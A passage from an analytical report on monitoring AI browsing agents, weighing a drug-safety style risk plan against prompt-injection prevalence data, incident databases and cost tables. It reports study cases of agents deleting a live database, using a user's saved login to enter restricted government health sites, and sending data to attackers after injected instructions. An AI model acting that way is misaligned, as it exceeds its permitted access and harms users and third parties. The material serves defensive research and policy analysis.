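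OpenAI declined the Washington report because it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The study did examine what an injection could do once it worked, rather than how often one would work. But companies expect some injections to succeed, so a risk plan should cover what happens when they do.

### Possible attacks and observed harm

These demonstrations establish that browsing creates new ways to cause harm. They don't show how often anyone suffers it.

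The answer depends partly on what agents encounter on the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection wordings and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The sites' own operators wrote four-fifths of these instructions. Many were meant to stop AI programs from using the site's content, to detect those programs or to make them praise a business. In the wider collection, which included two smaller sources, the most common instruction was to return random numbers.

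Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these instructions, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 0.6% for closed-source models, which their developers don't release for download.

Suppose an agent opens ten random pages in each session and obeys 0.6% of the instructions it finds on them. It would obey an instruction about once every 2 million sessions. A product with a million sessions a day would have about one case every two days, and most would be pranks or nuisances.

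That estimate could be much too high, because people don't visit pages at random and the instructions were rarer on the most popular sites. It could also be much too low, because the search could miss new wordings and other languages, it didn't cover private inboxes, and a hostile site can show its instructions only to AI agents. The models in the experiment were also summarising pages, without tools or anyone's logins.

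Google reported a similar scan of the public web in April 2026. It found jokes, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI away, along with a small number of crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that Forcepoint, another security company, published evidence of real-world attacks the same week. These findings measure attempts and don't show how many of them harmed anyone.

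The best source on victims is *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 199 incidents from news stories, company accounts and security reports. In 89 of them, researchers demonstrated an attack on a real product, and 76 of those attacks were prompt injections. Another 72 incidents harmed someone in the real world. Only two of these were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent was usually doing its task when it caused the harm, such as by deleting the wrong data or taking a major step that nobody had checked.

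*The Agent Incident Registry* has the same split. It attributes 285 of its 487 records to researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, and only five of those involved harm to a real party, compared with 179 of the other 202. The registry's creators work for a company that sells security for agents, so they have little commercial reason to play down the attacks.

News-based databases can obscure this distinction. The OECD incident monitor's entry *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026) describes the harm from the reported exploit as "direct and realized", although LayerX had taken only its own test file. Anyone who counted victims from such entries would greatly overestimate the damage so far.

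It would be just as wrong to conclude from Wang and colleagues' two cases that injections rarely hurt anyone. Someone whose emails an agent has leaked may never find out, whereas the owner of a deleted database soon notices. Only 17 of the 199 incidents involved browser agents; most involved coding agents and other tools. The counts also depend on the rules for inclusion. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports 695 failures between people and AI agents in two public databases, but neither total can be turned into a rate without the number of sessions, which is missing for both.

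Newer models cause these accidents too. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents offline and ran five models on them, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models repeated the harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the suspected cause. All five did more harm in the cases without an attacker than in those with prompt injection.

One reconstructed case involved a browser. Australia began an inquiry in September 2026 because an OpenAI agent had got into the government's health websites. In the reconstruction, the models used the browser's saved login to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of the 30 control runs.

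Errors in AI search are much better documented than any of this, for example in Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews. But the first premise is weaker for search, because an AI that answers from memory also makes mistakes. Search adds a source to the answer, which may make people trust it more. Nobody appears to have measured how many people were harmed by acting on a wrong answer.

### Testing, reporting and growth

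Arithmetic supports the premise about testing. In Wang and colleagues' study, a rebuilt incident that caused no harm in 15 runs could still have a harm rate as high as 20%, the same bound the rule of three gives. Real products need bounds thousands of times lower.

A company can often avoid the problem by limiting what the agent can reach. An agent with no access to a bank account can't empty it, and the company doesn't need 300,000 test sessions to know that. Firefox AI Mode, for instance, passes a page's main text to the AI only when the user clicks a button, and leaves out anything embedded from another site. The University of Washington describes it as the least risky browser in the study, and also the most limited in its capabilities.

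But the limit has to be built into the software. In early trials, Atlas outside agent mode sometimes included embedded content in its summaries, though in the main tests it consistently left that content out. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect that the restriction came from the model's training, and an attacker may be able to use prompts to override that training.

Existing tests also concentrate on attacks. *The Agent Incident Registry* found that all 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent benchmark involved an attacker. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. A company that relied on such a benchmark would not learn whether its agent might pay the wrong person by mistake.

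The premise about reporting is true of hidden harms, such as stolen data, but doubtful for obvious ones, such as a deleted inbox. If a company treats every lack of reports as a sign of hidden harm, no result could reassure it. The plan should therefore state in advance what would count as reassurance, such as a set number of checked sessions without an unrequested payment.

Use of a new feature will almost certainly grow quickly in a product as popular as ChatGPT, but probably not at most small companies. A start-up whose 500 users each run one session a day would take 600 days to reach 300,000 sessions. A large company can also choose to grow slowly, as Anthropic did with Claude in Chrome, so the premise of rapid growth is partly an argument for a staged rollout.

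### What would a plan cost?

The tools are cheap. Wang and colleagues spent $3.28 on each rebuilt incident, and testing a new model on the whole set costs between $0.54 and $47. At the price Anthropic reported for Clio, analysing a million conversations a day would cost about $180,000 a year. Agent sessions are longer, so analysing them would probably cost more.

Staff time matters more for a small company. In an invented example, a full plan might cost $60,000 in staff time to write, and an agent might do $200 of damage once in every 100,000 sessions.

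| Sessions a day | Cost in the first year | Expected damage in a year | Share the plan must prevent to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | About $240,000 | $730,000 | 33% |
| 1,000 | About $60,000 | $730 | It can't |

The severity of the harm can matter as much as the number of users. If the agent could make bank transfers and the typical loss were $20,000, the smaller product's expected damage would rise to $73,000 a year. A full plan might then be worthwhile even with 1,000 sessions a day, if it prevented most of the damage.

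The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a plan would prevent a third of the damage. Even after two decades of equivalent plans in medicine, nobody has shown how much harm they prevent. The best evidence for AI is indirect. When Wang and colleagues added defences to the rebuilt incidents, requiring the user's confirmation or tracking where data went eliminated the harm for all five models. A warning that named the hazard and its consequences also reduced the harm for all five, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results suggest that good fixes exist once somebody has identified the hazard, which a plan is meant to do.

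But the simulated user in these experiments approved only actions that the task required. Real people get tired of approval requests and approve them without checking, so confirmation would work less well in practice.

### Where the comparison with medicines fails

A company can switch off a browsing agent within hours, while a drug maker has to reach pharmacies, doctors and patients to recall a drug. This weakens the case for a long investigation before launch, because mistakes can be stopped quickly. But a fast fix is possible only if the company notices the problem and acts on it, and it can't reverse a payment or recall an email the agent has already sent. LayerX reported its findings to Perplexity in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026, and says neither company had produced a working fix by the time LayerX published the findings in June.

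The product also changes often. A tablet sold today has the same active ingredient as the one in the trial, but an AI agent may have had a new model since last month. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs on the cases it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the five other models on the same cases. It also avoided five mistakes that at least four of them had made. Extensive evidence about the old version would have been out of date. This supports having a short plan and frequent tests, since the next version could also be worse.

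Unlike a medicine's side effects, attackers adapt to the defences used against them. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that published new attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026. A good test score before launch therefore loses its value quickly, which is a reason to favour monitoring over one-off approval.

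The strongest reason to do more than the market demands is that agents can harm people who don't use them. A patient usually accepts a medicine's risks in exchange for its benefits. But when an agent fills a restaurant's evening with false bookings or sends a colleague's private file to a stranger, the person harmed gets nothing in return. The user may still be happy with the product, so the company may not lose a customer.

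Responsibility is also harder to assign, because an accident can involve one company's model, another's browser, a badly designed website and a vague request from the user. Public accounts are unreliable too. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

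In another respect, causes are easier to establish than in medicine, because a company can rerun an incident with and without the suspected cause. Wang and colleagues did this for a Replit coding agent that had deleted a customer's live database. Current models wiped the data in about half the runs when the software tests shared that database, and in none of 15 when the tests used a temporary one. So when the cause of an incident is uncertain, a company has reason to keep good records and should still investigate.

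Those records are the last big difference between AI browsers and medicines. AI browsers keep a history of the user's instructions, what the agent observed and how it responded at each step, according to *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026). A company that retains these histories depends less than a drug maker on voluntary reports and has less excuse for not knowing what its product did. But outsiders can't see the records, which strengthens the case for publishing results or letting an independent reviewer check them.

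On balance, these differences weaken the case for making a company prove its agent safe before launch and strengthen the case for monitoring it closely afterwards, with a plan short enough to revise for each version.

### The published positions

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop come closest to supporting the full medical model. Their report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, *Safe before Sale* (2023), draws on the FDA's oversight of medical devices. It proposes requiring developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many products, to demonstrate safety at approval gates, with scrutiny continuing after release.

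Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that regulatory approval copied directly from medicine would be a poor fit for the most advanced AI. They point out that the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate how likely many of the harms are, risks may spread from one system to another, and several companies share the work of building and running an AI.

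All four objections to approval apply to browsing, but most of them are weaker against a risk plan. A regulator asked to approve Claude in Chrome would have to decide whether the product was the model, the extension, or the two together with every website they might visit. A company writing a plan can list the agent's possible harms without settling the legal definition of the product. If it can't estimate how likely a harm is, it can say so under missing information.

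In a 2021 commentary for *JAMA Network Open*, Peter Embi took a narrower approach, using the word "algorithmovigilance" for evaluating and monitoring health care algorithms and preventing their adverse effects. An algorithm may perform differently for different patients, or get worse as circumstances change, so good initial results are not enough. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran and colleagues (2024) discussed which drug safety methods could help with AI in health care and suggested that the ideas could be useful elsewhere.

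This approach suits browsing better than approval does, because it focuses on what happens after release. But hospitals have a duty to look after the patient and trained staff who can recognise a bad result. A person using a browsing agent at home has no equivalent support, so the company would have to do more of the monitoring itself.

Critics of medical-style rules fear delay, paperwork and an advantage for big companies. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that stricter US drug rules had more than halved the number of new medicines, with little benefit to patients. He was criticizing a requirement that companies prove their drugs work before selling them. A risk plan that a company writes for itself would cause much less delay, although the staged rollout that goes with it might add some weeks.

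Some evidence supports the worry that regulation favours big companies. After the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer technology suppliers and were more likely to drop small ones, which made the market more concentrated (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023). Most of the effect had faded by the end of that year, but not in advertising. A long compulsory plan could have a similar effect on AI start-ups.

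Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, because a small developer can release an agent with full access to people's accounts. A better approach would be to require less work for agents that can do little damage and to give everyone a free template and a shared set of tests.

The complaint about paperwork is the hardest to answer, because a company could complete every section of a plan without changing what it does, much as some drug companies met their reporting duties with weak surveys. A plan is worth having only if it contains commitments someone can check, such as a result that would stop the rollout and a named person with the authority to stop it.

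### Three levels of browsing

The case for monitoring gets much stronger as the agent gains access:

| | Search and read | Browse while logged out | Act with the user's logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harm | A wrong or manipulated answer | A false booking, spam or a form sent with the wrong details | A stolen file, an unwanted payment or a deleted inbox |
| Severity | Usually low, but high for some health and money questions | Low to moderate, often for someone other than the user | Up to the loss of savings or private data |
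| Reversibility | Usually correctable until someone acts on it | Often, if someone notices in time | Often impossible |
| Visibility | Low when the answer looks plausible | Low for the user and often for the victim | High for deletion, very low for theft |
| Spread | Very wide, because one bad page can affect many answers | Wide if many agents use the same site | Fewer users, but one attack can reach many of them |
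| Proportionate monitoring | A short list of risks and regular checks of sampled answers | A short plan, a staged rollout and a way for website owners to complain | A full plan, active surveillance and an independent reviewer |

When an AI only searches the web and reads pages, surveillance like a medicine's would usually be excessive. The main danger is a wrong answer that sounds plausible, and a company can look for such answers without tracking individual users. It could have experts grade a sample of answers before each change of model, with extra questions about health, money and law. It should also test how the model handles satire and manipulated pages.

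This level is low-risk only if the assistant can't access private data. In four of the attacks that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the product sent data to the attacker when it displayed the AI's reply, without a click from the user. A search tool that can also read the user's emails or saved conversations therefore needs a plan for data theft, even if it can't press buttons.

An agent that browses while logged out can't empty the user's inbox or use a saved bank login. It can still pass on whatever the user has typed into the conversation, and it can bother other people. The company should count how many forms the agent submits, investigate sudden rises, and check a sample of the forms against users' requests. It should also give website owners an address for reporting problems, because they may see the damage first. A plan of a few pages would be enough for most products with this level of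 access.

Web browsing does need surveillance comparable to a medicine's when the agent acts with the user's logins. The harms can be severe, irreversible and invisible, and demonstrations and reported accidents show that current agents can cause them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise users to be cautious with agentic browser features in general, and they single out Claude in Chrome because its extension gives it particularly strong powers.

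The surveillance should be about as thorough as a medicine's, though its form would differ. Before launch, the company would write a full plan like the sample one for a browsing agent and specify which results would halt the rollout. After launch, it would search its logs every day for unrequested payments, messages and deletions, and treat any credible case of theft as urgent. It would also ask a random sample of users what had gone wrong, and publish the rates of problems it found with the number of sessions used to calculate them. An independent reviewer should be able to see the records and delay the next stage of the rollout.

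A small company could do less of the counting, since a few thousand sessions provide little evidence about rare harms. It should compensate with tighter limits, such as letting the agent prepare a payment but having the user send it from the bank's own page. Removing that limit later would move the product to a more dangerous level, so the company should write the fuller plan first.
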